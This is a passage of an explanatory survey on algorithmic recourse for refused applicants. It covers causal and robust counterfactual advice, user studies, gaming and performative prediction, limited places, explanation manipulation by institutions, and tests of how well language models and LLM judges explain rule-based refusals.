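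*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how much it can matter that changing one feature changes another. In one example, a lender approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1 unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 would need 0.5 more income if their spending stayed the same, but people who earn more tend to spend more. If spending rises by α for each extra unit of income, the applicant needs a raise of 0.5 / (1 − α). An applicant who spends half of any raise therefore needs 1 more unit of income, twice what a method that holds spending fixed would recommend, and no raise is enough if they spend all of it.

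Ignoring causes can also make advice too demanding. Suppose the invented lender's applicant would use 30 cents of every extra dollar of income to repay debt. Each extra $10,000 of income would then add 2 points directly and 0.9 through lower debt, so a raise of about $6,900 would be enough, rather than $10,000.

Solving the causal problem produces an action as well as a profile. The best action may involve something the decision function doesn't use, such as a training course that leads to better-paid work.

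Even experimental data cannot fully determine which causal model is right. Plečko and colleagues construct two models that fit the same observations and would give the same results in any experiment. For one person, who scores 0.5 and needs 1, the same action raises the score to 1.5 under one model and leaves it at 0.5 under the other. Experiments cannot distinguish the models because they show how an action affects people in general, not how the same person would have done both with and without it. According to Karimi and colleagues, researchers often compute only a profile because a causal model requires extra assumptions.

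Even a correct causal model cannot guarantee that the advice will work, because other circumstances change before the person tries again. Plečko and colleagues imagine a student who scores 0 on an exam with a pass mark of 1. Attending office hours adds exactly 1 point, so the student would pass the retake if everything else stayed the same. But the score also depends on stress and sleep, which will be different next time. Allowing for these changes reduces the chance of passing to one half. The researchers therefore search for the easiest action with a high enough probability of success, and propose estimating that probability partly from records of the same people before and after they acted. A lender could collect such records from people who reapply.

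Until a lender has a causal model, it should be careful about what it promises. The invented lender can truthfully say "If you repaid $7,000 of your debt and nothing else changed, we would approve this loan" without such a model, because the statement only describes a profile it would approve. "Repay $7,000 and you will get the loan" is a prediction about the applicant's life. It could be wrong for someone who empties a savings account to repay the debt, if the lender also counts savings.

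### Limits that only the person knows

A model of how facts affect one another still omits much of what determines whether a particular person can make a change. One applicant might be able to work more hours, while another has to look after a child. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose that, before any advice is computed, each person marks the facts they cannot change and ranks the rest by how hard they are to change. The marked facts become *hard constraints*, which the advice must respect, and the ranking becomes *soft constraints*, which give harder changes a larger penalty.

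Budde and colleagues tested how hard constraints affect recourse, using simulated loan applicants modelled on German credit data. In principle, every applicant could change their income, their savings, and the amount and duration of the loan. Changing either of the last two means asking for a different loan. The researchers then ruled out some of these changes at random for each applicant. They compared an exact solver, which knew the true causal model, with a much faster neural network they trained to give advice.

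| Facts each applicant could change | Exact solver: advice would succeed | Neural network: advice would succeed | Neural network: resulting profile was plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

A profile counted as plausible if it was at least as likely, given the data, as the applicant's current one. The exact solver could recommend only plausible profiles, so it more and more often found nothing to recommend. The neural network nearly always found something, but it did so by recommending combinations of facts that are rare in the data and perhaps unattainable, which its success rate does not reflect.

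The average cost of the successful advice is also misleading because it leaves out people who had no successful advice. For the exact solver, it rose only from 0.057 to 0.077 as the number of facts people could change fell from four to one. The experiment's constraints were random, so the percentages don't show how many real applicants lack recourse, but they suggest that an institution will overestimate how many people have recourse if it assumes that everyone can change the same things.

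### Advice that survives a model update

A method that looks for the smallest sufficient change will usually recommend a profile that barely qualifies. Suppose the invented lender's applicant gets a $10,000 raise, but the lender has meanwhile updated its formula with new repayment data, raising the penalty for debt from 3 to 3.1. The applicant now scores 12 − 3.1 + 1 = 9.9, and the lender refuses again.

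*Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) surveys attempts to prevent this. Researchers commonly measure *validity after retraining*, the percentage of counterfactual explanations that still work once developers have updated the model. The retraining may use newer data, a different part of the old data, or only different random starting values. Advice can fail even without new data, because several models can be about equally accurate overall and still treat the same person differently. Advice that works for one of them is likely to fail for another.

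Many of the remedies aim beyond the cut-off. Some methods find the small change to the model that would do the most damage, and then look for the cheapest advice that would survive it. If the invented lender expects each weight to move by at most 0.1, the worst case for this applicant is

1.9 × income − 3.1 × debt + 0.9 × number of credit cards.

To score 10 under that formula, they would need a raise of about $14,200 instead of $10,000. In more complex models, a high score is not always enough, because very similar profiles may score much lower. Some methods therefore require those similar profiles to score well too, and others check the advice against every model within a set distance of the current one.

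Advice with a safety margin is harder for applicants to follow. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in simulated competitions for a fixed number of places. The cut-off moved from round to round, partly because many people followed advice at once. When the advice aimed at the latest cut-off, only about 40% of the people who followed it fully and reapplied got a place. The researchers trained a system by trial and error to choose a higher target, so that the advice would stay good for up to five rounds. Its success rate could reach about 95%, but the longer the advice had to last, the harder the changes became and the fewer people completed them and reapplied.

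The simulation treats the facts as independent, so it leaves out the causal effects that Karimi and colleagues added. The basic trade-off would probably remain even with those effects included. An institution should therefore consider how long people need to act on its advice. A margin large enough for five years of updates would needlessly burden someone who could repay their debt next month.

### How people respond to the advice

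Researchers who minimise distance or cost generally assume that people will accept the smallest change and act on it. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima tested this assumption in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) with 362 workers in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants submitted details such as their education, job position and working hours, and imagined applying for a loan worth a third of their annual income. The fictional lender refused everyone because a hidden rule barred loans above a quarter of annual income.

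Each participant then received five recommendations, based on the profiles of people who earned enough to qualify. One had the fewest changes, one had the smallest total change, and the researchers picked the other three at random. Participants rated each recommendation from 1 to 7 on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and on whether they would carry it out.

Tominaga and colleagues analysed 1,738 ratings and found no detectable relationship between the size of the suggested change and whether people found the explanation reasonable. People were most willing to act on the smallest changes. Their willingness fell as the changes grew slightly larger, then levelled off. Some people distrusted small changes. One participant, told to go from junior college to university, responded "That's it?" Some people who received long lists of changes blamed themselves, including one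 who wrote "I realize how much I'm not enough".

That last response is worrying, because the recommendations left out income, which was the only thing that mattered. Participants were accepting false explanations of why the lender had refused them, so an institution can't use acceptance as evidence that its explanations are accurate. The results on willingness are more favourable to the standard measures, which can identify the easiest changes but are poor guides to what people will do among harder ones. Participants were also only stating their intentions, and none had to follow the advice.

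In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos asked online participants to act as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. A simple model used four skills to score each student, and the participant planned up to four courses, each of which raised one skill by a point. The plan had to get the student to qualify, preferably soon, because the student was struggling to pay rent. Participants earned a larger bonus for a faster successful plan.

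Some participants were given a counterfactual explanation, which listed skill levels that would have succeeded. Others were given *reason codes*, a list of the three most important skills in order, similar to the principal reasons that US lenders give. The system that produced the explanations did not take the course timetable into account. The recommended courses fitted into two semesters in some tasks but took three in others, where a different choice would have qualified the student in two.

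A second experiment compared reason codes with a bar chart of how much each skill counted, and a third compared them with a pair of counterfactual explanations. The three experiments had 100, 100 and 102 participants, and each participant used both formats in their experiment.

| Experiment | Explanation | Students accepted | Semesters when the advice fitted the timetable | Semesters when it clashed |
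|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

A single counterfactual explanation didn't get significantly more students accepted than reason codes did. When it clashed with the timetable, most participants followed it anyway and lost time, whereas reason codes helped participants find a substitute. Two counterfactual explanations raised the acceptance rate considerably, but participants still lost time unless at least one explanation fitted the timetable. When one did, in a version of the third experiment's task, participants took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 with reason codes.

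In each experiment, about three quarters of participants nevertheless preferred the alternative to reason codes. They liked the exact numbers in the counterfactual explanations, even though those numbers could lead them to a slower plan. Asking people which explanation they prefer is therefore a poor way to choose one.

The experiments don't show that reason codes are better in general. The average times include only accepted students, and roughly a quarter of the students given reason codes were not accepted. The scoring model was also unusually easy to reason about, since more of any skill always helped and one skill could make up for another. But people often have circumstances like the timetable, which matter to them and which no distance measure includes. Upadhyay and colleagues didn't test a notice that combined both formats, which might give people a definite target and enough information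 to find another route.

An institution could also let people describe their circumstances. *Understanding the User Perception and Experience of Interactive Algorithmic Recourse Customization* (2024) reports an experiment in which 30 people played refused loan applicants and could adjust the advice over up to five rounds. Depending on the version of the system, they could set limits ("my income can rise by at most $200"), weight each change by how hard it would be, do both, or do neither.

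Participants found the advice more actionable and satisfying when they had any kind of control, but using the controls took more mental effort. They found useful advice in 91.7% of attempts with limits, 90% with weights and 95% with both. Limits and weights produced advice of similar quality, but limits were less frustrating. Twenty-three of the 30 participants questioned what the weights did, and one complained that the system still changed facts they had given a weight of 10. When participants could set limits, they used the weights much less.

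Half the participants preferred both kinds of control, while eight thought having both was unnecessary. Fourteen wanted some interaction however well the system could personalise its advice, partly to see other options. The sample was small, mostly male and young, and participants invented the circumstances they described, so the success rates may not carry over to real applicants.

People understood the weights least, and the weights are the part of the system closest to a cost function. It seems easier to say "I can't earn more this year" than to put a number on how much harder a raise would be than repaying a debt. So an institution should ask about limits first, then use distance as a rough way to choose among the remaining changes. The drawback, which Budde and colleagues found, is that adding limits leaves more people with no recourse.

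In the invented loan example, the lender could ask whether the applicant can change their income or debt, by how much and by when. If the applicant says they can't get a raise but could sell a car to repay the debt, the lender should recommend repaying $7,000, even if its distance measure ranked the raise first.

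## Preventing gaming and advice that stops working

When applicants follow a lender's advice, their new records join the data the lender uses to build its next model. Thousands of these records can change that model, although a single one makes no difference. Whether the advice still works afterwards depends largely on whether it made applicants more likely to repay or only raised their scores.

### What happens when many applicants open credit cards

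The invented lender's applicant can gain the missing 2 points by earning more, reducing their debt or getting two more credit cards. Suppose the lender gives a point for each card because people with several cards repaid more often in its old records. Other banks had checked these people's finances before giving them cards, so the cards were a sign that they could repay, not a cause of it.

Suppose that among people with this applicant's income and debt, 100 have three cards and 90% of them would repay, while 300 have one card and 70% of them would repay. If the lender advises the 300 to open two more cards and they all do, 400 people will have three cards, and 90 + 210 = 300 of them would repay. The repayment rate for people with three cards will have fallen from 90% to 75%, although nobody's ability to repay has changed.

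If enough people do this, the card count tells the lender almost nothing about repayment. Suppose the lender then refits its formula to recent records and gets

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt,

with approval from 9 instead of 10, because applicants no longer get a point for the one card most of them have.

| What the applicant did | Old score (needs 10) | New score (needs 9) | Result after the refit |
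|---|---|---|---|
| Earned $10,000 more | 12 − 3 + 1 = 10 | 12 − 3 = 9 | Approved |
| Repaid $6,667 of debt | 10 − 1 + 1 = 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Approved |
| Opened two more cards | 10 − 3 + 3 = 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Refused |

The applicant who opened cards on the lender's advice is 2 points short again. Someone with the same income and debt who had three cards all along also drops from 10 to 7, and loses a loan they would have got if the lender had not advised other people to open cards.

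Researchers call a prediction *performative* when making it changes the thing it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which an institution trains and deploys a model, people respond, the data change, and the institution has to retrain the model. For example, a family might buy books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. The cycle can also happen without any manipulation. If a navigation system sends everyone leaving a concert down the same quick road, the road becomes congested. Similarly, an applicant may open credit cards in good faith because a bank told them to. This is still gaming, because the word refers to the effect of the change, whatever the applicant intended.

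### Advice that makes people better qualified

Standard methods of finding recourse check only whether the model would accept the person after they follow the advice. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that admits visitors without a recent Covid test if a model predicts that they are not infected. The model relies partly on symptoms, so the easiest advice for a visitor with a cough to follow may be to take cough drops, which would get them in without making them any less infectious.

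Their alternative method solves a different problem:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to P(qualified after a) ≥ γ.

"Qualified" means having the quality the decision should track, such as being able to repay, and γ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The decision function no longer appears in the condition. Only actions that affect a cause of that quality can help meet the condition, so the invented lender would not recommend credit cards.

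The applicant still needs the lender to say yes. König and colleagues show that a sufficiently accurate model will recognise most real improvements. If it approves people whose estimated probability of being qualified is above t, it will approve someone who follows the advice with a probability of at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t).

When γ is 95% and t is 50%, the advice guarantees a 90% chance of approval. If a stricter lender sets t at 90%, the same advice guarantees only a 50% chance, and the lender would have to raise γ to 99% to guarantee 90% again.

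They compared the methods in four simulated settings, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In one setting, a company predicted programming skill partly from activity on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. The standard methods recommended that every rejected applicant improve their GitHub profile, such as by posting more often, and almost nobody became more skilled by doing so. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. The original model accepted people who followed either kind of advice. But when the researchers trained other models on the same data to about the same accuracy, those models usually rejected people who had followed the standard advice and accepted most of those who had become more skilled.

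Improvement generally takes more effort, since earning a degree takes far more work than writing a few posts. The method also requires knowledge of what causes what, which these experiments assumed was correct. For some decisions, the target itself is vague. For example, a company can't work out which actions would make someone a better employee if it can't say what makes a good one.

A list of causal facts does not rule out gaming either. Debt probably affects the invented applicant's ability to repay, but borrowing $7,000 from a relative to repay the bank would improve their record without improving their finances. The lender therefore needs to consider both which fact people would change and how they are likely to change it.

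### When advice survives a refit

In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025), König, Fokkema and colleagues asked whether advice about causes always still works after the model is refitted. They call advice *performatively valid* if the best possible updated model would accept everyone who met the original model's criteria by following the advice. This must hold no matter how many of these people are in the new data.

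The answer depends on *effects*, which are facts that result from the quality but don't produce it. A busy GitHub profile is an effect of being a good programmer, whereas a degree in software engineering can make someone a better one. König and colleagues prove that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can become invalid in only two ways. It may tell people to change an effect, as the advice about credit cards did. Or an effect may have influenced who received the advice or what it recommended, which can invalidate even advice to get a degree.

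In their example, half the applicants for a programming job have a degree. All of those applicants have busy GitHub profiles, and 55% are qualified. Among applicants without a degree, 45% are qualified, and only those 45% have busy profiles. The company groups applicants by degree and profile and accepts any group in which at least half are qualified. It therefore rejects only people with neither a degree nor a busy profile, and advises them to get a degree.

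A degree does make people more likely to be qualified. But the profiles had already identified the people least able to work independently, and only about 18% of them become qualified by getting one. Suppose the company refits its model to 1,000 records, 200 of them from people who followed the advice:

| Applicants with a degree and a busy profile | Number | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Had a degree originally | 400 | 220 |
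| Got a degree on the company's advice | 200 | about 36 |
| Total | 600 | about 256 (43%) |

The total is below half, so the updated model rejects the whole group, including the 400 who never needed advice. The company could prevent this by ignoring GitHub profiles, but that could make its decisions much less accurate. The people who write the explanations may also have no say over the model.

Advice that changes only causes remains valid under either of two conditions. The first is that the unrecorded influences on a person are different when the person reapplies, as when a decision depends partly on someone's mood that day. The second is that the person's new facts reveal as much about those influences as the old ones did. The second condition holds in many common statistical models, including those where each fact is a weighted sum of its causes plus random variation. Neither condition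 ensures that advice to change effects remains valid.

The researchers tested both kinds of advice on five kinds of simulated data and on a causal model fitted to real college admissions data, where the aim was to predict first-year grades. They then refitted each model to data that included people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate for people who had followed standard advice fell by nearly 80%. The rate for people who had followed improvement-focused advice did not change in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the experiment shows how badly standard advice can fail but not how often it does.

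### Choosing a model that allows for people's responses

A lender could also try to predict how people will respond before it settles on a formula. Refitting the formula afterwards may not end the problem. Once the formula ignores credit cards, applicants have no reason to open extra ones, so after a while the number of cards may predict repayment again. A lender that refits automatically could then start counting cards again, which would restart the cycle.

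A model is *stable* if the lender would get the same model again after refitting it to the data that results from its use. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to search for one. The simulation predicts how people would respond to the current model and how their actions would change both their recorded facts and their true outcomes. It then fits a new model to the predicted data and repeats these steps until the model stops changing.

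This requires a known causal graph, a score that adds up weighted facts, and effort that grows with the square of each change. Under these assumptions, the best action is the same whatever a person's starting point, so the method is more useful for choosing a scoring formula than for advising individuals. Avasarala and colleagues prove that the procedure settles if people's responses are weak enough, but on their data the proof covers only extremely weak responses. In practice the procedure settled with much stronger responses, although one version failed to settle on simulated loan data when people responded strongly.

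The researchers also used records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. The easier changes were to make, the worse a formula that ignored people's responses did compared with a stable one. The outcomes were repayment scores generated by another model, so the experiment doesn't show how these clients would have repaid after acting on advice. The researchers also didn't measure how much of the change was gaming. The results support the claim that lenders should allow for people's responses more strongly than the claim that stable models reduce gaming.

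### How real improvement can lower accuracy

Advice can make a model less accurate even if everyone who follows it really improves. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) explain in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that a good model makes few mistakes about people far below its cut-off and many more about people near it. Standard advice moves people from far below the cut-off to near it.

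In their worked example, a model refuses half of all applicants and is wrong about roughly one applicant in ten. Everyone it refused then improves just enough to reach the cut-off, where people are as likely to default as to repay. The model approves them all and is wrong about half of them, or 25% of all applicants. Its existing mistakes about the people it had already approved bring the error rate to about 31%. If the refused applicants had only gamed the score, the error rate would have been 50%.

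Even though the error rate rises, many people in the example become much more likely to repay, and some get loans they can afford. But half of the new borrowers default, which hurts them as well as the lender. The share who default depends on the cut-off. If a lender approves only people who are at least 95% likely to repay, and the improvement is real, about 5% of those who just reach the cut-off would default.

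Fokkema and colleagues tested this on three real datasets with ten models and three ways of generating advice. They had to estimate whether people would be qualified after changing. On two of the datasets the error rate usually rose, from 21% to 30% in one typical case, but in another case it fell from 15% to 5%. Results for the third were too uncertain to show whether the error rate rose or fell.

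A lender that expects many people to follow its advice can protect itself by raising the cut-off. Suppose every applicant within 2 points of the invented lender's cut-off will open cards to reach it, so the lender raises the cut-off from 10 points to 12. Someone who already had 10 would then open two cards to reach 12, while someone with 8 would not try. The lender would approve the same people as before it offered any advice, but some of them would have to open pointless cards first. If applicants made real improvements instead, the lender would get safer borrowers but no more of them. *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification* (Fokkema, 2023) warns in a plain-language summary that this strategy protects the lender's accuracy by making loans harder to get.

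### When there are not enough places

Honest effort can also fail when an institution has a fixed number of places. Suppose the invented lender has money for 40 loans, and exactly 40 of its 100 applicants score at least 10. If 20 applicants with 8 points increase their incomes by $10,000, then 60 people will qualify for 40 loans. The formula is the same and the improvement is real, but the lender has to turn away 20 qualified applicants.

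Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies this problem in six populations, four of them based on real data. People who were advised to aim for the old cut-off put in effort but had hardly better chances than people who had no advice. This fits the simulations by Ceccon and colleagues, where such advice usually failed. Aiming higher worked better, but the number of places was still fixed. If there is room for 40% of applicants, at most two thirds of those refused can get in later, and only if everyone who was originally accepted loses their place.

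Jabbari also compared giving everyone the same higher target with giving each person their own. Personal targets led to the highest acceptance rates, but often required more change than the gain justified. In one test on Californian income data, personal targets got 51.4% of rejected applicants accepted with an average change of 1.11 units. A common target did about as well with a change of 0.61 units.

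The method can also withhold advice from people whose effort would probably be wasted. In one simulated population, advising everyone who could reach their target raised the average effort from 0.148 to 0.223, while the share accepted rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%. Withholding advice can therefore spare people a lot of futile work, but it also affects who gets a chance. The method's objective does not require it to treat groups equally. On one real dataset, it advised about 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, and advice raised men's acceptance rate by about 23 percentage points and women's by 11.

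The same problem can arise with several lenders. If three applicants work to qualify with the same lender because it is the easiest for them to satisfy, and it has only one loan left, two of them will have done the work for nothing. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) proposes a central planner that matches applicants to lenders and keeps the total effort of their changes low. Everyone can have their best option if the lenders they can most easily satisfy have enough loans. If there are fewer loans than applicants, some people will miss out however good the matching is. Competing banks have no such planner, but a city that allocates public housing might.

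An institution with limited places should not promise rejected applicants that a specific change will get them in. It could truthfully tell them the cut-off score in the last round and how much the cut-off has moved in recent years. They could then judge whether another attempt is worth the effort.

### How an institution can manipulate the explanation

Auditors sometimes look for discrimination by comparing how much applicants from different groups would have to change to get a loan. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a dishonest lender could pass this test and still favour one group.

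Many search methods start from the person's own profile and adjust it step by step until no small change improves the result. They can stop at a difficult solution and miss an easier one elsewhere. The researchers trained models to exploit this weakness, so that the search ended at a difficult solution for an ordinary profile but found an easy one after a tiny alteration to the profile. A lender could secretly make that alteration for the group it prefers. In one illustration, changing a man's age by half a year was enough for the search to find the easier solution.

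They tried this on data about American communities, where the favourable outcome was a prediction of low violent crime. An auditor would see advice requiring an average change of 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. With the secret alteration, the average change required of the others fell to 1.8. The manipulated model was almost as accurate as an ordinary one (80.9% compared with 81.2%). On German credit data, the same trick roughly halved the size of the change required of men.

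Slack and colleagues also found some defences. Adding random noise to each profile before the search reduced the hidden advantage in the crime data from about 20 times to 1.2 times, but accuracy fell to 75.3%. Using fewer facts in the search helped, as did using a smaller model, though that also reduced accuracy. An exact solver like the one Ustun and colleagues used for simple scoring formulas should avoid the problem because it always finds the easiest solution.

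Later work shows that an institution may be able to manipulate explanations without tampering with the model. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou ran ten search methods on one refused credit application from an Australian dataset. One method found no answer. Another changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, while a third changed all 14 facts, including the applicant's sex. By switching methods, a lender could get an explanation that mentioned any fact it chose. It could also adjust the settings of a single method, or rerun a method that involves chance until it got a convenient answer.

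This makes explanation hacking easy. An auditor who only reads the lender's notices will probably miss both kinds of manipulation. It would be safer to query the decision function directly, run several search methods from slightly different starting profiles, and compare the easiest change found for each group. The auditor should also check that the lender runs its own search on applicants' real facts.

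### Applicants who write for a language model

When language models screen job applications, applicants can change the text of a CV much more easily than they could change their income or debt. König and colleagues mention CV keywords, which may be associated with being qualified even though adding them does not make anyone better at the job. König and colleagues also note in their later paper that people can game a system without access to it. They might, for instance, copy the style of successful applications.

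Neither paper measured how applicants adapt their writing to language-model screeners. The GitHub results came from simulations in which people followed the advice exactly, so they don't show how common or effective rewriting is. An employer could test its own screener by submitting pairs of applications that make the same claims in different words. If the scores differ, the wording is affecting them. The employer could then check whether high-scoring applicants still do well in interviews and at work once many people have adopted the higher-scoring wording.

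Applicants who rewrite an application to add a qualification they forgot to mention aren't gaming the system, because they give the employer better information. Describing the same experience in phrases the screener scores highly doesn't do this, and if everyone learns these phrases, applicants who write plainly will be at a disadvantage. An agent that explains a rejection should therefore say which evidence was missing, not which words would have scored better.

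### What each remedy costs the applicant

Recommending only changes to causal facts is the most direct way to avoid gaming, but it makes the advice harder to follow and leaves some people with none. The invented applicant might need a loan this month and be able to open two cards in a week, but have no prospect of a raise. If the lender promised to honour the advice about cards, it would have to lend to people who were no more likely to repay than before. König and colleagues accept, however, that gaming may be justified when a model is doing something morally questionable. For example, if a model penalises people for their neighbourhood, they may have good reason to use a different address.

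The lender could instead remove credit cards from the formula. Nobody would then waste time opening them, and the lender could explain the whole rule without encouraging gaming. But this would hurt people whose cards were the best evidence that they would repay. In the invented example, applicants with three cards originally had a 90% repayment rate, but without that information they look the same as people with a 70% rate. Removing a fact is most attractive when it adds little accuracy or when people can change it very easily.

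Withholding details is cheaper for the lender, which can keep its formula without telling applicants that cards matter. However, applicants may find out anyway, and those with well-informed friends will probably find out first. Secrecy also makes mistakes in an applicant's file harder to find. The lender can reduce this problem by letting applicants see and correct the whole file while keeping the exact weights private. Applicants still would not know how much each fact counted, so they could not easily tell whether an error was why they were refused.

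## Testing whether a language model's advice works

An institution that finds recourse by running its decision function knows that the change it recommends would reverse the decision. It doesn't have that assurance when a language model writes the advice, even if every sentence in the notice is true. The advice tends to fail in different ways depending on whether fixed rules or the model itself made the decision.

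### A true reason that leaves the family refused

In Arunkumar's public-housing case, Gemma-4-12B's explanation to a refused family cited assets over the $100,000 limit but omitted that owning a home also disqualified the family. The prompt contained the rules and the application, which were enough to identify both reasons.

This explanation would pass most tests, because the rule it cites did apply and a reader could predict the refusal from it. Arunkumar uses a different test, recourse validity, and computes it from the rules. A program tries every combination of new values for the facts that the explanation gives as reasons, while all other facts stay the same. The explanation is recourse-valid if any combination leads to approval. This one fails because it cites only the assets, and no level of assets is low enough for approval while the family owns the home.

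The program never changes what the person asked for. A student who wants a Pell grant, a US grant for undergraduates in financial need, gets no recourse from learning that they would qualify for a different kind of aid.

### Why the explanation must touch every reason

Arunkumar defines a *reason* as a minimal set of facts that guarantees a refusal whatever the other facts are. The family's assets are one reason and its home is another. A reason can also combine several facts. Under the rules for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, applicants are ineligible if they are enrolled in college at least half-time and meet no student exemption. Neither fact alone makes an applicant ineligible, so changing either one removes the reason.

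Suppose that this student's income is also over the limit, which is enough for a refusal by itself.

| Facts the explanation cites | Changes the student reason? | Changes the income reason? | Could acting on it succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment and the missing exemption | Yes | No | No |
| Income | No | Yes | No |
| Enrolment and income | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If an explanation cites nothing from one of the reasons, all the facts in that reason stay the same, and by definition they are enough for a refusal. If it cites at least one fact from every reason, the facts that stay the same no longer contain a complete reason, so some values of the cited facts must lead to approval. A recourse-valid explanation can be incomplete. The last explanation in the table never mentions the exemption, and 23% of the recourse-valid explanations that Arunkumar scored left something out.

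A single reason can be enough for recourse if all the reasons for a refusal share a fact, since changing that fact removes them all. This happened in one of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar studied. In each of the other six, at least 95% of the refusals with several reasons had no single correct reason that gave recourse. An institution can calculate this percentage for its own rules before any language model writes a notice.

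### How often models give recourse

Three of the rule systems cover US benefits: SNAP, public housing and federal student aid. The other four control access to computer systems, for example by deciding who may edit a shared document. Arunkumar turned each of the seven into a program and drew 30 refusals with several reasons and 30 with only one from each, for a total of 420 cases.

Twenty language models then explained these refusals. Eleven were small open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters, four were open models with 27 to 32 billion, and five were commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model received the rules, the request and the decision, and in the standard version of the task it wrote two to four sentences for an audit log. The larger open models and the commercial models explained only refusals that had several reasons. The models answered each prompt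 five times and, across several versions of the task, produced 141,750 explanations.

When a refusal had several reasons, the small open models gave recourse in 23% to 70% of cases, the larger open models in 44% to 97%, and the commercial models in 92% to 99%. Four open models scored between 40% and 77% without reasoning before they answered, and between 89% and 99% with it.

Every group did worse as the number of reasons grew:

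| Reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Open models with reasoning | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

When there was only one reason, the small models gave recourse 89% of the time, so they could usually find a reason but often stopped after the first. The last row is based on only 34 cases. Arunkumar reran three of the commercial models on those cases with more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 76% to 93% and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 78%.

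Combining explanations from several small models may not help much, because the models often give the same reason. In a further test with an artificial set of rules, when two open models each gave a single reason, they gave the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 37% to 48% expected by chance. They tended to give striking reasons, such as an attempt to write data to an unknown website.

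### Why checking for correctness is not enough

One way to judge a check is to pick at random one explanation that gives recourse and one that doesn't, and see whether the check scores the first higher. A perfect check always does, and one no better than chance does half the time. On refusals with a single reason, checking whether small models had cited a real reason scored the explanation that gave recourse higher 93% of the time. On refusals with several reasons, across all 20 models, the same check did so 49% of the time, and two other measures of correctness did so 48% of the time.

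Choosing the model with the most correct explanations could be a mistake. Phi-4-14B cited a real reason in 93% of its explanations but gave recourse in only 57%, while Gemma-4-31B cited a real reason in 80% and gave recourse in 97%. Counting the facts in an explanation was a better guide to whether it worked than checking whether those facts were correct, and picked the working explanation 75% of the time.

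Institutions often use another language model to judge explanations, and the wording of the question it is asked matters a great deal. Arunkumar gave three judges the rules, the case and an explanation, and asked them to rate separately, from 1 to 5, whether the explanation's reasons were true and whether changing exactly the facts it named would get the request approved. The last two columns show how often each rating was higher for a working explanation than for a failing one.

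| Judge | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | "Are the reasons true?" | "Would acting on it work?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 62% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 57% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 56% | 67% |

Even a perfect judge of truth would approve the explanation about the family's assets, so the judges' leniency about truth is not the main problem. Asking about the outcome fixes this only if the judge can work out the outcome, and Qwen3.8-27B often couldn't. An institution that wants to use a judge should therefore first try it on cases where the rules give a definite answer.

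### Better prompts and better information

Arunkumar's simplest remedy was to tell the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. This helped all 14 open models that had started below 90%. Gemma-3-12B improved most, from 23% to 84%. When a refusal had four or more reasons, the small models still averaged only 43%. Their explanations also became longer, and ten of the 11 cited a larger share of facts that had nothing to do with the refusal. Two open models that were given this instruction and also reasoned first reached 97% and 98%.

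Asking for advice achieved almost nothing, though it seems the more natural request. When Arunkumar told three small models to say exactly what the person would need to change, their scores moved by between −6 and +2 percentage points. Misunderstanding the purpose of the explanation was evidently not why they had missed the other reasons.

The same three models averaged 95% when the prompt contained every reason, computed from the rules. But when Gemma-4-31B saw only the request and the decision, without the rules, its score fell from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on public housing. An agent that explains the decisions of a system it can't inspect also lacks the rules.

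### Carrying out the advice exactly

Recourse validity is a lenient standard because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would work. For example, a notice telling the family to give up the home and reduce its assets to $110,000 would be recourse-valid because it cites both facts, but a family that followed it exactly would still be over the limit.

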